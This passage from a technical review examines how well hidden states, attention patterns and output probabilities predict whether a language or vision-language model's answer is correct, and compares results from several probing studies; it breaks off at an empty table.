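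The comparison with RLCR is more reliable than the comparison with the untrained model, whose reported figures are inconsistent. Xiao, Xu and Gan describe the untrained model as severely overconfident, but on one geometry test they report an accuracy of 51.4% and an ECE of 0.773. At that accuracy, overconfidence could produce an ECE of at most 0.486. They also report two different starting ECEs for the 8B version, 0.204 and 0.401.

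A test with the images removed gives the clearest sign that training made stated confidence depend more on the image. On maths problems that need a diagram, the 4B model's average stated confidence before training was 0.926 with the diagram and 0.698 without it. These averages were 0.937 and 0.532 after RLCR, and 0.834 and 0.218 after VL-Calibration. Both methods reward the model for stating its confidence accurately, but neither rewards calibrated probabilities on the answer tokens, so those probabilities could remain as overconfident as before.

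## Why internal features can carry more than an output score

A model can still give an answer token high probability when a photograph is too dark to make out, and after post-training it can do the same on questions it often gets wrong. Researchers have therefore looked for signs of error in the hidden states and attention patterns that produce the probability. These internal features contain more information than the output, which is the usual argument for using them, but the argument is weaker than it looks for language models with large vocabularies.

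### The data-processing inequality

A network computes its token probabilities p from the final hidden state h, and a confidence score is then computed from p. The data-processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory, says that computing one quantity from another cannot add information about a third. If I(A; B) is the mutual information between A and B, meaning how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other, then

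I(correctness; score) ≤ I(correctness; p) ≤ I(correctness; h)

Suppose a model gives a softmax confidence of 0.8 on each of 200 questions, and gets 95 of the first hundred right and 65 of the second hundred. The confidence is perfectly calibrated, since 80% of the answers are right, but it is the same for every answer, so it cannot rank right answers above wrong ones and its AUROC is 0.5. If the hidden states differ between the two groups, a classifier that takes them as input could score the first group 0.95 and the second 0.65, which would give an AUROC of 0.73.

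Liang and colleagues extend this chain in both directions. The hidden state is a sum of updates from attention heads, which move information between tokens, and feed-forward networks, which process each token's vector separately. At the other end, the token probabilities determine a distribution over meanings. Each stage determines the next and loses something on the way:

- Adding up the updates loses which component contributed what.
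- The final normalisation loses the length of the hidden state.
- The softmax loses any constant added to all the logits.
- Grouping answers by meaning loses their wording.

Losing information matters only if the prediction target depends on it. Losing information about wording matters little for predicting correctness. In tests by Liang and colleagues, the amount of variation in wording within one meaning was only weakly related to correctness.

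The inequality also applies to the text and the hidden states. A fixed model computes every hidden state from the prompt and the text so far, so that text contains at least as much information about correctness as any hidden state does. An expert could grade the answer from the text alone. The inequality therefore doesn't fully justify using internal features. They are useful if the network has already turned the text into a form from which a simple classifier can predict errors.

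### How much the full probability vector retains

The second inequality in the chain is often close to an equality. A hidden state in Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 numbers, while the vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens. *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) describes the softmax bottleneck, a familiar drawback of this mismatch in which a small hidden state cannot produce every possible distribution over a large vocabulary. The same mismatch makes it easier to recover the hidden state from the probabilities.

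Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, prove that the probabilities reveal the final hidden state up to a linear transformation. Dividing one token's probability by another's cancels the softmax denominator. If wₖ is token k's row in the unembedding matrix W, and h is now the hidden state after normalisation, then

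log(pₖ / pⱼ) = (wₖ − wⱼ) · h

Each ratio gives one linear equation in the unknown h. For Llama, 4,096 independent equations are enough, and the vocabulary provides far more equations than that. The proof requires the chosen equations to be independent, but they may not be if some tokens have nearly the same row. Nazir and colleagues avoid this in practice by using a random set of tokens slightly larger than the minimum.

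Independent equations can still be hard to solve precisely if some directions in the hidden state barely affect the logits, because small rounding errors in the probabilities then become large errors in h. Liang and colleagues found that in Llama 3.1 8B, 3,962 of the 4,096 directions account for 99% of the variation that W can express, and the other 134 contain 4.4% of the hidden state's squared length. In two Qwen2.5 models, the weakly expressed directions contain 22.3%. A probe could predict correctness quite well from these directions alone, but adding them to the other directions barely helped because most of their signal is duplicated there.

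Most of the information loss therefore happens later, when a score reduces some 128,000 probabilities to one number. Liang and colleagues compared probabilities with hidden states, but they summarised the probabilities with ten statistics, such as mean entropy and the margin between the top two tokens. Adding the hidden state from layer 17 raised AUROC on trivia by only 0.004 to 0.024. The gain reflects information that the ten statistics miss, some of which may also be present in the full probability vector.

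Classifiers with few labels lose much more information. Three labels give only two independent probability ratios, and so only two equations for the 768 numbers in a BERT hidden state. Texts whose hidden states differ in hundreds of other directions can therefore receive exactly the same probabilities. This makes the argument for internal features stronger for the classifiers that Xiao and colleagues tested in 2022 than for a language model whose full output is available. The argument is also stronger for commercial language models that reveal only 20 token probabilities at each step, although outsiders can't read those models' hidden states.

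### Earlier layers and other tokens

Even a full probability vector covers only one token position and only the last layer. A score for a whole answer has to combine many positions, and only a few tokens may determine whether the answer is right. *GENUINE* (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks which legal items to carry and receives a list of illegal ones, a mistake that depends on the single word "legal". The method parses the answer into a grammatical tree, attaches a probability, an entropy and a hidden state to each word, and trains a small network to learn which parts of the tree matter.

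Layers differ too. Chen, de Melo and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, asked models whether they could answer a question, before they generated anything. They applied the unembedding rows for "Yes" and "No" to the hidden state at every layer and token:

P(Yes) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w_Yes − w_No) · h))

For Llama 8B on school maths problems, the value that best separated questions the model could answer from those it could not came from layer 27, rather than from the last layer and last token. Searching across many layers and tokens will favour some positions by luck, so the best position may change on new questions. Chen and colleagues instead use a weighted average called Internal Confidence, which doesn't require finding the best position. The average is centred on the last layer and last token, with weights proportional to exp(−α × distance²), where α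 sets how quickly the weights fall off. It uses information from nearby layers and tokens without any labelled examples.

### The constant that softmax ignores

Adding the same number to every logit multiplies every exponential in the softmax by the same factor, which cancels. Any score computed from the probabilities is then unchanged too. The energy score does change, because it uses the logits before this cancellation:

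energy = −log Σₖ exp(zₖ)

| Logits | Softmax probabilities | Entropy (nats) | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | 0.83 | −2.41 |
| 12, 11, 10 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | 0.83 | −12.41 |
| 1, 0, −1 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | 0.83 | −1.41 |

*A Unified Uncertainty Representation for Graph Neural Networks via Doubly-Spectral Stochastic Expansion* (2026) derives that adding a constant *a* to every logit lowers the energy by exactly *a*. For a written answer, *D²HScore* (2025) computes the energy at each token with a temperature of 0.7, then averages these values over the answer.

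The energy score is meant to catch unfamiliar inputs. Softmax probabilities only compare the options, so one can be high even if no option fits well. *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (2026) points out that inputs far from the training data can produce a confident softmax, and that temperature scaling does not address this. It proposes energy as a better guide, which should be low for easy, familiar inputs and high for difficult or unfamiliar ones. The second row of the table would count as the most familiar by this score.

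The overall level of the logits may not show how familiar the input is. Pretraining minimises cross-entropy, which depends on the logits only through the softmax, so the loss does not reward the model for producing 12, 11 and 10 on familiar text and 2, 1 and 0 on unfamiliar text. *Semantic Energy* (2025), which uses logits instead of probabilities to compare sampled answers, acknowledges that logits are not strictly energies. It attributes any energy-like behaviour to how developers initialise and regularise the network.

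*Estimating LLM Uncertainty with Evidence* (2025) argues that regularisation during training restrains the size of the logits, so they grow large only where the model is highly confident. But a model can express confidence through the gaps between logits without raising their overall level. If a penalty on squared logits completely determined that level, the logits for the probabilities in the table would be 1, 0 and −1, which average zero and give the smallest penalty. Their energy of −1.41 is the average log probability of the three options. Under such a penalty, energy would therefore add no information to the probabilities.

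In practice, training mostly regularises the weights, so the overall level of the logits may still vary with how familiar the input is, but this has to be tested for each model. Plaut and colleagues found that the largest logit usually ranked answers worse than softmax confidence did, which is discouraging for predicting correctness. However, their exam-style questions were not chosen to be unfamiliar, so they did not test energy's main purpose, which is detecting unfamiliar inputs.

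A large vocabulary also usually makes it possible to recover the lost constant. Raising 128,000 logits by exactly the same amount would require moving the hidden state in a direction that affects every token equally, and W generally has no such direction. Anyone who has W and the full probability vector can therefore solve for h, recompute the logits and obtain the energy. The constant can't be recovered mainly in classifiers with few labels, or when only a few probabilities are available.

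### Linear probes

A linear probe is the simplest way to predict correctness from a hidden state. A researcher runs the model on questions with known answers, stores a hidden state for each response, labels the response right or wrong, and fits

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(v · h + b)))

The vector v has one weight for each number in the hidden state, and b is a constant. The hidden state may come from the last token of the answer, from an average over its tokens, or from several layers joined. Srey and colleagues compare these choices and fit their probes with cross-entropy on the right-or-wrong labels.

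Fitting with cross-entropy penalises overconfidence, unlike training on rewards. Cross-entropy is a proper loss, so it favours probabilities that match how often answers are correct, at least on data like the training data.

P(Yes) from Chen and colleagues has the same form as a linear probe, but its direction comes from the unembedding matrix. A trained probe can use any direction in the hidden state, including ones that have little effect on the next token. It can therefore detect signs of an error that do not appear in the model's output.

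A linear probe can also fail to recover information that is present in its input. With two options and a logit gap d, softmax confidence is 0.98 at both d = 4 and d = −4, but only 0.5 at d = 0. A linear function of d can't be high at both ends and low in the middle, so a linear probe given only d could not reproduce softmax confidence, even though d completely determines it.

The data-processing inequality assumes an ideal reader with unlimited data and computation, who can use all the information in a signal. A small classifier trained on a few hundred or thousand answers may not be able to, so it may do better with a processed signal than with the raw state it came from. Srey and colleagues found that adding output probabilities to hidden-state features reliably improved the ranking of answers. Part of the reason may be that a sequence probability draws on every token, whereas a single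 hidden state corresponds to only one. Wang and colleagues combine the two because they think hidden states capture meaning but lack precise information about the uncertainty of generation. However, the final hidden state determines the next token's whole distribution, so the problem is extracting that information.

Probes can also succeed without detecting whether a particular answer is correct. Suppose a test has equal numbers of history and chemistry questions, and a model gets 60% of the history questions and 80% of the chemistry questions right. A probe that detects only the subject and predicts 0.6 or 0.8 would be perfectly calibrated on this test and have an AUROC of 0.62. But it could not distinguish correct history answers from wrong ones, and its prediction for a geography question would be arbitrary. Srey and colleagues suggest that raw hidden states contain task-specific patterns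 of this kind, which would explain why probes trained on them lose much of their advantage on other tasks.

The training labels also limit a probe. Some probes are trained to predict another uncertainty score, often semantic entropy, so that developers need to sample repeated answers only when preparing the training data. Training them requires no answer key, but they inherit the faults of the score they predict. Semantic entropy, for example, misses errors that every sample repeats.

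A model can learn a falsehood in the same way it learns facts. If its internal states for the two look alike, a probe will score them alike, whatever labels the probe was trained on.

### Distance and density scores

A probe is trained to separate right answers from wrong ones, and it will return some probability for any input at all. Distance scores measure instead how far an input's hidden state lies from those of a reference set. The most common is the Mahalanobis distance,

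d(h)² = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

where μ is the average hidden state in the reference set and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the hidden states spread around that average. Dividing by the spread matters because hidden states vary much more in some directions than in others. Take two uncorrelated directions with standard deviations of 3 and 1. The points (3, 0) and (0, 3) are equally far from the average in ordinary distance, but their Mahalanobis distances are 1 and 3. Only the second is unusual for the reference set.

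Estimating the covariance Σ takes a lot of data. For a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, Σ has about 8.4 million distinct entries. The estimate cannot be inverted with fewer than 4,097 reference texts unless the researcher compresses the states or adds a correction. Some texts also look unusual for reasons unrelated to the task. A relative version of the score handles this by subtracting the distance to a broad background collection of texts.

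Distance scores suit cases like the severe low light in Ferdous's test of food photographs, where token probability gave little warning of Qwen2-VL's errors. The distance between the model's hidden states for these photographs and those for well-lit ones might well have risen sharply. But it might also have risen in moderate low light, where the model was still 92% accurate, and a strict threshold would then have rejected mostly correct answers.

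A model can be right on unfamiliar inputs and wrong on familiar ones. It may correctly add two numbers in a question written in a rare language, and it may repeat a popular misconception when answering an ordinarily worded question. A density score would flag the first case but not the second. It detects errors only to the extent that the model makes more mistakes on inputs far from the reference set.

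The raw distance isn't a probability either. Across the reference set, the squared Mahalanobis distance averages about the number of dimensions, so with 4,096 dimensions a typical text has a distance of about 64. To turn the distance into a probability that an answer is right, a developer has to fit a curve or a set of bins to labelled answers, and the result then depends on those answers, just as a fitted temperature does. SATMD, one of the features that Srey and colleagues tested, computes distances for individual tokens at several layers and trains a supervised model to predict correctness from them. This training also needs labels, but the probe has far fewer parameters to fit than one trained on raw hidden states.

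### Dispersion across layers and samples

Another group of scores measures how much hidden states vary within one computation, or between repeated answers. Chain-of-embedding scores follow the hidden state from layer to layer. If M(a, b) is the length of the difference between two states and A(a, b) is the angle between them, one such score, CoE-R, is

CoE-R = (1/L) Σₗ [ M(hₗ, hₗ₊₁) / M(h₀, h_L) − A(hₗ, hₗ₊₁) / A(h₀, h_L) ]

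The first term compares the length of each step with the distance from start to finish, and the second compares the angle of each step with the angle from start to finish. Suppose a state with two numbers moves from (1, 0) to (0, 1) in two steps. If it passes through (1, 1), the score is 0.21. If it passes through (2, 2), both steps still turn by 45 degrees but are longer, and the score rises to 1.08, so the longer path counts as more confident. A related score, CoE-C, treats each step as an arrow with length M and direction A, averages the arrows and takes the length of the result, so steps with very different angles partly cancel.

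These scores can be computed from a single answer without labels. They might detect an answer that the model reached by an unusual path even though its final probabilities look normal. But the training objective doesn't link a longer path to a right answer, so the observed connection may weaken or reverse in another model. A trained probe that takes the score as an input can at least learn the sign of this connection from data.

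Dispersion across samples is closer to semantic entropy. INSIDE, as Liang and colleagues describe it, samples several answers, takes a hidden state from a middle layer for each, and computes the eigenvalues of their covariance matrix, which measure how widely the states spread in each independent direction. The method needs no second model to judge whether two answers mean the same thing, and it can treat "Lyon" and "Marseille" as closer than "Lyon" and "a kind of cheese". But it still measures agreement among the answers. On multiple-choice questions in Liang and colleagues' test, the sampled answers produced nearly identical hidden states, and INSIDE ranked them no better than chance.

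### Attention-based scores

When a user asks a question about a supplied document, a model may answer from the document or from what it learned in training, and it can give the same confident answer either way. Different sets of updates can even produce the same hidden state. For example, the total is (3, 1) whether an attention head that reads the document adds (3, 0) and a feed-forward network adds (0, 1), or the two updates are swapped. No score computed from that hidden state or from the output could distinguish the two cases.

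Here the information lost in the sum is exactly what the user wants, so a score has to look at the components. Each attention head gives every earlier token a weight, and the weights add up to one. The lookback ratio compares the average weight on the supplied text with the average weight on the tokens the model has already written:

lookback ratio = context average / (context average + generated average)

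If a head puts 0.6 of its attention on a 100-token document and 0.4 on ten generated tokens, the average attention per token is 0.006 for the document and 0.04 for the generated tokens. The ratio of the document average to the sum of both averages is 0.13. With 0.9 on the document and 0.1 on the generated tokens, the ratio is 0.47. A probe takes the ratios from all heads and layers and learns which ones predict an error. Srey and colleagues include this feature among those they test for predicting correctness in general.

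A high ratio doesn't prove that the model used the document. A head's update also depends on the vectors it reads from each token, so a large weight on a token with a small vector contributes little. A model can also attend strongly to a passage and misinterpret it. Liang and colleagues note that most of these methods are meant to detect whether the model relied on the document, but are tested on whether the document supports the answer. An answer given from memory can be supported by the document even though the model didn't rely on it.

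Attention can also determine how much each token counts. Some scores average the token probabilities using attention weights, so that easily predicted words are less likely to mask a low-probability year in a long sentence. These scores still depend on the output probabilities, so better weighting won't reveal the error if the model gives the wrong year a high probability.

### Epistemic uncertainty as a gap between features

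Most of these methods began as heuristics. Bakman, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps*, try to derive one from a definition. They start from the same split that Tomov and colleagues use, in which epistemic uncertainty is the KL divergence of the model's distribution from the true one. The true distribution is unknown, so they replace it with that of an ideal model: the same network with the best possible instructions placed before the question. The two models share all their weights and differ only in their hidden states, h* for the ideal model and h for the real one. This allows a bound for each token:

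KL divergence ≤ 2 ‖W‖ ‖h* − h‖

The bound holds because a token's log probability is its logit minus the logarithm of the softmax denominator. Moving the hidden state from h to h* changes each logit by at most ‖W‖ ‖h* − h‖, where ‖W‖ is the largest factor by which the unembedding matrix W can stretch a vector. The logarithm of the denominator changes by no more than the largest change in any logit, so the log probability changes by at most 2‖W‖ ‖h* − h‖.

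The next step writes the difference between the hidden states as a sum over directions vᵢ:

h* − h = Σᵢ (βᵢ − αᵢ) vᵢ

Here αᵢ is how strongly the real model activates direction i, and βᵢ is how strongly the ideal model would. This holds algebraically for any set of directions that spans the space. To interpret the gaps between αᵢ and βᵢ, Bakman and colleagues rely on the linear representation hypothesis, according to which networks encode high-level concepts approximately as single directions.

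For questions about a supplied document, they propose three such concepts: relying on the document rather than memory, understanding it, and answering honestly. They find a direction for each from a few labelled examples. At test time the method takes the dot product of the hidden state with each direction and combines the three results, so it needs no sampling. It never computes the ideal model's activations, so ranking answers this way makes sense only if those activations stay roughly the same across questions.

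The derivation helps explain why a hidden state might reveal missing knowledge, but it does not establish that this score measures missing knowledge. A small gap guarantees a small divergence, but a large gap can also occur with a small divergence. For example, if the hidden state moves in a direction that shifts all the logits almost equally, the probabilities hardly change. The bound can also be too loose to be informative. With ‖W‖ = 10 and a gap of 1, it allows a divergence of 20 nats, but a model that spread its probability evenly over 128,000 tokens when only one was right would have a divergence of only 11.8 nats.

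Bakman and colleagues chose the three concepts by intuition about where current models fall short, and they call them a hypothesis. Other directions may contribute more to the gap, and mathematics or recall of facts would need a different set. The ideal model is only as good as prompting can make it, so the gap doesn't include errors that no instructions could correct. The theory differs from an ordinary probe in using only a few directions, chosen for their meaning. Because the score combines only three numbers, it has less room to overfit its training questions, which could make it more reliable on new ones.

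## Head-to-head tests of features and output probabilities

A probe is trained on answers labeled right or wrong, which gives it an advantage over raw softmax confidence. If a probe on hidden states outperforms softmax confidence, the gain may come from those labels rather than from the hidden states. The fair comparison is with a probe trained on the same labels but given only output probabilities.

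Using labels to recalibrate a single score with a strictly increasing function can lower its expected calibration error (ECE) but leaves its AUROC unchanged. A large drop in ECE from a hidden-state probe is therefore weak evidence that hidden states are more informative than output probabilities, since recalibrating softmax confidence might have lowered ECE as much. A gain in AUROC over a single output score is stronger evidence, but a probe that combines several output probabilities can also raise AUROC.

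### Nineteen inputs to the same probe

Srey and colleagues trained a linear probe on each of 19 features, all with the same labels. They used five models with 4 to 12 billion parameters from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, and seven datasets of three task types: short factual answers, yes-or-no questions and multiple choice. Each dataset supplied about 1,000 greedy answers, 80% of them for training. Some of the results:

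| Input to the probe | ECE, same dataset | AUROC, same dataset | AUROC, other dataset of same type | AUROC, other task type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state, averaged over tokens and layers | 0.227 | 0.828 | 0.797 | 0.640 |
| Hidden state, last token and layer | 0.216 | 0.819 | 0.792 | 0.603 |
| Lookback ratio | 0.208 | 0.824 | 0.821 | 0.547 |
| Attention to recent tokens | 0.216 | 0.812 | 0.774 | 0.530 |
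| Ten highest token probabilities | 0.185 | 0.753 | 0.639 | 0.588 |
| Highest token probability | 0.282 | 0.572 | 0.585 | 0.571 |
| Token entropy | 0.326 | 0.583 | 0.389 | 0.421 |
| Internal variance | 0.154 | 0.756 | 0.760 | 0.746 |
| SATMD (distance score) | 0.624 | 0.648 | 0.561 | 0.458 |

The same-dataset figures are averages over all five models, while the last two columns cover only Qwen3 8B, so the columns are not strictly comparable. Internal variance combines the average token entropy with two measures of how much the hidden states differ between layers.

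Within a dataset, hidden states and attention rank answers best. A probe given the averaged hidden state leads one given only the highest token probability by 0.256, but leads one given the ten highest by just 0.075. This smaller lead may come partly from recognising subjects on which the model often fails.

The single-number scores look suspiciously weak. Token probability has an AUROC of 0.572, which is far lower than Plaut and colleagues found for their better chat models on multiple choice, and also lower than the same kind of score achieves without training on the long texts described below. A probe on one number has little to learn except whether high values mean right or wrong, and if it learns the wrong direction, it reverses the ranking. Srey and colleagues observed such reversals in scores that measure variation between layers. Token entropy's AUROC of 0.389 on other datasets of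 the same type also suggests a reversal, and reversing all those rankings would have given 0.611. Assuming that low entropy means a better answer would have given the right direction without labels.

### Calibration of the probes

None of the probes was well calibrated. Even the best, which used internal variance, had an ECE of 0.154. This is surprising because the probes were trained with a proper loss and tested on new questions from the same dataset. A probe that always predicted the model's overall accuracy would have had an ECE near zero.

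The stopping rule may explain part of this. Training ended when AUROC on validation data had not improved for 20 passes through the training set. When the probe uses a single score, AUROC stops changing once the probe ranks answers in the right direction, long before its probabilities have settled. With 800 answers in batches of 32, 20 passes contain 500 updates, and each moves the probe's constant term by roughly 0.001. If the constant started at zero, it would reach about 0.5, which corresponds to a probability of 0.62. If 80% of the answers were right, the probe would still be underconfident by 0.18.

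Probes on raw hidden states probably have the opposite problem, overconfidence on new answers, because they fit thousands of weights to 800 answers. Rescaling a probe's outputs using held-out data might reduce either error. The ECE figures are therefore better evidence about this training procedure than about the information in each feature, and they don't show whether a probe is better calibrated than softmax confidence after temperature scaling.

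### Other datasets and other tasks

The strongest features performed almost as well when the dataset changed but the task type stayed the same. The lookback ratio kept an AUROC of 0.821 on Qwen3 8B. When the task type changed, its AUROC fell to 0.547, close to chance, and the two hidden-state features fell to 0.640 and 0.603. These drops would be expected if the probes had partly learned patterns specific to one question format.

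Srey and colleagues conclude that structured and compressed features are more robust under shift, and they name internal variance and the top token probabilities as examples. The results for internal variance support this well. Its AUROC stayed near 0.75 everywhere, and it overtook the hidden states when the task type changed. The case for the ten highest token probabilities is weaker. Their AUROC fell less than attention's did, but it started low and ended at 0.588, still below that of the averaged hidden state.

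Compression alone doesn't explain the success of internal variance either. The three components of internal variance had AUROCs of 0.661, 0.584 and 0.421 on other task types when tested separately. Combining them may reduce the risk of learning a reversed ranking. On Gemma 3 12B the order of the features changed considerably, and no feature dominated.

Small neural network probes improved results for some weak features within a dataset but helped little with hidden states and attention, and they generally did worse than linear probes after a shift. The features with the highest AUROC after a shift were not always the best calibrated.

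### The number and quality of labels

A useful probe doesn't need many labels. For the stronger features of Qwen3 8B, AUROC rose quickly with the number of training answers, but improved only modestly after 128 to 256. A developer could grade that many answers by hand for one task, but would have to do it again for each new task where the probe fails to transfer.

Label quality is a larger problem. Many studies grade free-text answers by word overlap with a reference answer. Srey and colleagues compared three automatic graders with a human on 100 answers from each of three datasets. On SciQ, a set of science questions, ROUGE-L, a common overlap measure, matched the human's grades on only 55% of answers, while a language model used as a grader matched them on 94%. On the other two datasets, ROUGE-L matched on 85% and 95% of answers, and the language model on 98% and 97%.

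Probes trained on the judge's labels had the highest AUROC. The comparison somewhat favours them because the test labels also came from the judge. But the judge's labels matched the human's so closely that most of the probes' advantage is probably real.

Faulty labels can distort AUROC comparisons as well as add noise. Santilli and colleagues (2025), cited by Srey and colleagues, found that this happens when the grader and the uncertainty score share a bias towards answers of a certain length. Suppose a model answers 100 questions correctly, half in two words and half in a full sentence. A grader based on word overlap may mark the sentences wrong because most of their words are missing from the reference answer. The sentences will also tend to have lower sequence probabilities because they are longer. If the grader marks all the sentences wrong and they all have lower probabilities than the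 two-word answers, sequence probability gets an AUROC of 1.0 even though the model made no errors.

A probe trained on those labels could learn to detect length from the hidden state and appear to perform just as well. The bias can inflate the measured performance of either kind of signal, and a comparison may favor whichever correlates more strongly with length. Santilli and colleagues found that judge models are less prone to this bias than word-overlap metrics.

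The prompt also affects how well probes work. When Srey and colleagues asked for one sentence of reasoning before the answer, most probes ranked answers less well than when the model answered directly. Longer reasoning recovered part of the loss. On competition maths, however, reasoning raised both Gemma's accuracy and the probes' AUROC.

Computing the features from only the answer tokens at the end of the reasoning improved some hidden-state features but made several probability-based features much worse. The decline fits Welch and colleagues' finding that, in vision-language models, the answer's probability became uninformative once the reasoning had mentioned the answer.

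### Claims in long texts

A harder test is whether a probe trained on short benchmark answers can find errors in long texts. Srey and colleagues had three models write about 500 people, cities, films and other subjects, then split the texts into individual claims. They trained one set of probes on about 7,000 benchmark answers and another on 256 claims from biographies. The table gives average AUROC over eight other groups of texts:

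| Score | Labels used | Qwen3 8B | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | None | 0.682 | 0.606 | 0.662 |
| Energy | None | 0.684 | 0.627 | 0.616 |
| Semantic entropy, five samples | None | 0.668 | 0.626 | 0.634 |
| Last hidden state | Benchmarks | 0.577 | 0.587 | 0.551 |
| Internal variance | Benchmarks | 0.681 | 0.591 | 0.660 |
| Top probabilities at every layer | Benchmarks | 0.687 | 0.606 | 0.609 |
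| Last hidden state | Biographies | 0.620 | 0.594 | 0.562 |

No method was best on all three models. Token entropy, which needs no labels, came within about 0.02 of the best result on each, with standard errors of around 0.01. The better probes needed thousands of labels and gave almost no improvement in ranking over this plain output-probability score.

Labels helped when the test texts were similar to the labeled ones. On the first set of biographies, a probe on Qwen3 8B's last hidden state, trained on 256 claims, had an AUROC of 0.782, compared with 0.669 for token entropy. On the other eight groups, the probe's AUROC fell to 0.620, below entropy's 0.682. The probe is therefore a reasonable choice for a developer who knows what the system will write about, but entropy would be better otherwise.

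The grading also changed between the two settings. For the first set of biographies, the judge received reference evidence and had to mark any unsupported claim as wrong, but it had no such evidence for the other groups. It accepted 33% of Qwen's claims in the first set and 67% in a second set of biographies. The people and the prompt also differed, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of grading, but the change in grading may account for some of the loss under transfer.

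A further experiment complicates the idea that probes detect a model's internal information about its own errors. Srey and colleagues passed Qwen3 8B's texts through Qwen3 4B and computed internal variance from the smaller model. The benchmark-trained probe had an AUROC of 0.687, slightly higher than the 0.681 it reached with Qwen3 8B's own hidden states. For Gemma's texts, switching to Qwen3 4B raised AUROC from 0.591 to 0.629. Much of the signal must therefore be recoverable by running another model on the finished text. Other pairings failed, and a lookback probe on Gemma scored 0.441 on Qwen's texts, worse than guessing.

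### Equal labels for visual questions

A vision-language model's hidden states might encode that a photograph is poor even when the probability of its answer doesn't drop, so probes could in principle help more with these models. In *HARMONY*, Mushtaq, Fabian and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 113 million parameters to predict whether an answer was correct, using the text of the question and answer, the probability of each answer token, and the hidden states from one layer.

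Their comparison includes two other trained methods, which makes it possible to separate the effect of labels from that of hidden states. LARS is a transformer that receives text and token probabilities. MSF is a small network that receives pooled hidden states. The AUROC values for LLaVA-13B on everyday reasoning (A-OKVQA), photographs by blind people (VizWiz) and pathology images (PathVQA) were:

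| Method | Labels | A-OKVQA | VizWiz | PathVQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length-normalised probability | No | 0.775 | 0.756 | 0.824 |
| Semantic entropy | No | 0.808 | 0.709 | 0.642 |
| LARS (probabilities) | Yes | 0.815 | 0.853 | 0.969 |
| MSF (hidden states) | Yes | 0.776 | 0.864 | 0.965 |
| HARMONY (both) | Yes | 0.837 | 0.887 | 0.973 |

On the pathology images, MSF's AUROC was 0.141 higher than that of raw probability. Supervision, rather than hidden states, could account for the whole gain, because LARS scored slightly higher than MSF without using hidden states. The pathology scores are high enough to suggest that some kinds of question are much harder for the model than others, and that all the trained methods learned to recognise the harder kinds.

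MSF and LARS differ in architecture as well as in their inputs. Mushtaq and colleagues removed the architectural difference by training the same transformer on different inputs, using LLaVA-13B and A-OKVQA. Text alone gave an AUROC of 0.595. Adding token probabilities raised it to 0.802, while adding hidden states instead raised it to 0.807. The difference of 0.005 is well within the sampling error for 1,145 test questions, which is a little over 0.01, so neither signal was clearly better under supervised training. Adding both raised AUROC to 0.837.

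On VizWiz, MSF beat LARS on all four models, by 0.003 to 0.052, but on A-OKVQA it lost on three of the four. This fits the idea that hidden states help most when the fault lies in the image, because VizWiz photographs are often too unclear for the question to be answered. However, MSF's lead on VizWiz is not reliable, since it nearly vanishes for one model.

Hidden-state methods also allow a choice of layer, which probability methods do not. Mushtaq and colleagues tried several layers for LLaVA-7B, and their main results match those from the best one. Across those layers, HARMONY's AUROC on A-OKVQA ranged from 0.808 to 0.840. Even the lowest value is above the 0.799 for LARS, so choosing the best layer accounts for only part of HARMONY's advantage.

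If a user of LLaVA-7B accepts a 10% error rate on the A-OKVQA questions it answers, the model can answer 61% of the questions in the dataset with HARMONY, compared with 51% with LARS and 44% with MSF. But HARMONY needed about 2,000 labelled answers to match length-normalised probability, which needs none, and about 6,000 to beat the other trained methods. For linear probes on text, 128 to 256 were enough, probably because they have far fewer weights to fit than HARMONY's transformer.

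### A detector for ungrounded answers

*FaithSCAN* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) predicts whether an answer is faithful to the image by combining token probabilities, entropies and hidden states with features from the image encoder. A larger vision-language model supplied the training labels by comparing each answer with the image and a reference answer. After human checkers excluded ambiguous questions, their judgments agreed with these labels in 95% to 99% of cases.

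Tong and colleagues trained on 2,000 answers per dataset and tested three vision-language models. The figures below average their published AUROC values over the three models and three datasets. For the trained methods, the last column averages cases where the training and test data came from different datasets. Scores that don't require training are the same in both columns.

| Method | Trained | Same dataset | Different dataset |
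|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive entropy | No | 0.572 | 0.572 |
| Semantic entropy | No | 0.588 | 0.588 |
| P(True) | No | 0.672 | 0.672 |
| Logistic regression | Yes | 0.713 | 0.574 |
| FaithSCAN | Yes | 0.753 | 0.576 |

FaithSCAN had the best average within a dataset, although it ranked first in only three of the nine model-dataset combinations. When the dataset changed, its lead over logistic regression almost vanished and it fell well behind P(True). Since P(True) is an output-probability score, this result does not favour hidden states.

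Tong and colleagues attribute the failures to differences between kinds of error. One dataset contains many questions with false premises, such as asking for the colour of earrings that a girl isn't wearing, while another concentrates on objects and scenes. A detector trained on objects and scenes scored 0.393 and 0.412 on false premises for two of the models, so its ranking of the answers was partly reversed. Training on all the datasets together gave 0.796 and 0.749 for the same models, close to or somewhat below the scores from training on false premises alone. Such combined training requires someone to anticipate the kinds of error the detector will encounter.

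One of their experiments trained on both token probabilities and hidden states, using the same labels. Hidden states of the answer tokens were the most useful token-level input, followed by entropy, while the probability of the chosen token added little. Image features helped mainly on POPE, which asks whether an object is present. This is better evidence for hidden states than the comparison with untrained scores, but it comes from a single dataset, and the test data were of the same kind as the training data.

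Both vision studies measure ranking and selective prediction, not calibration, so their results don't show whether a detector's score can be read as a probability.

### Confidence before and after the answer

Some systems need a confidence estimate before the model answers, for instance to decide whether to search for documents. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (Kale, 2027) compared estimates made before and after answering questions about facts, logic and maths. Stated confidence was generally better after the answer. On maths questions, the average ECE for GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 0.29 to 0.21, and AUROC rose from 0.61 to 0.77. For five open models, ECE fell from 0.33 to 0.28 and AUROC rose only from 0.59 to 0.62.

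Kale then trained linear probes on the open models' hidden states and compared them with the same models' stated confidence:

| Change from stated confidence to probe | Facts | Maths | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|
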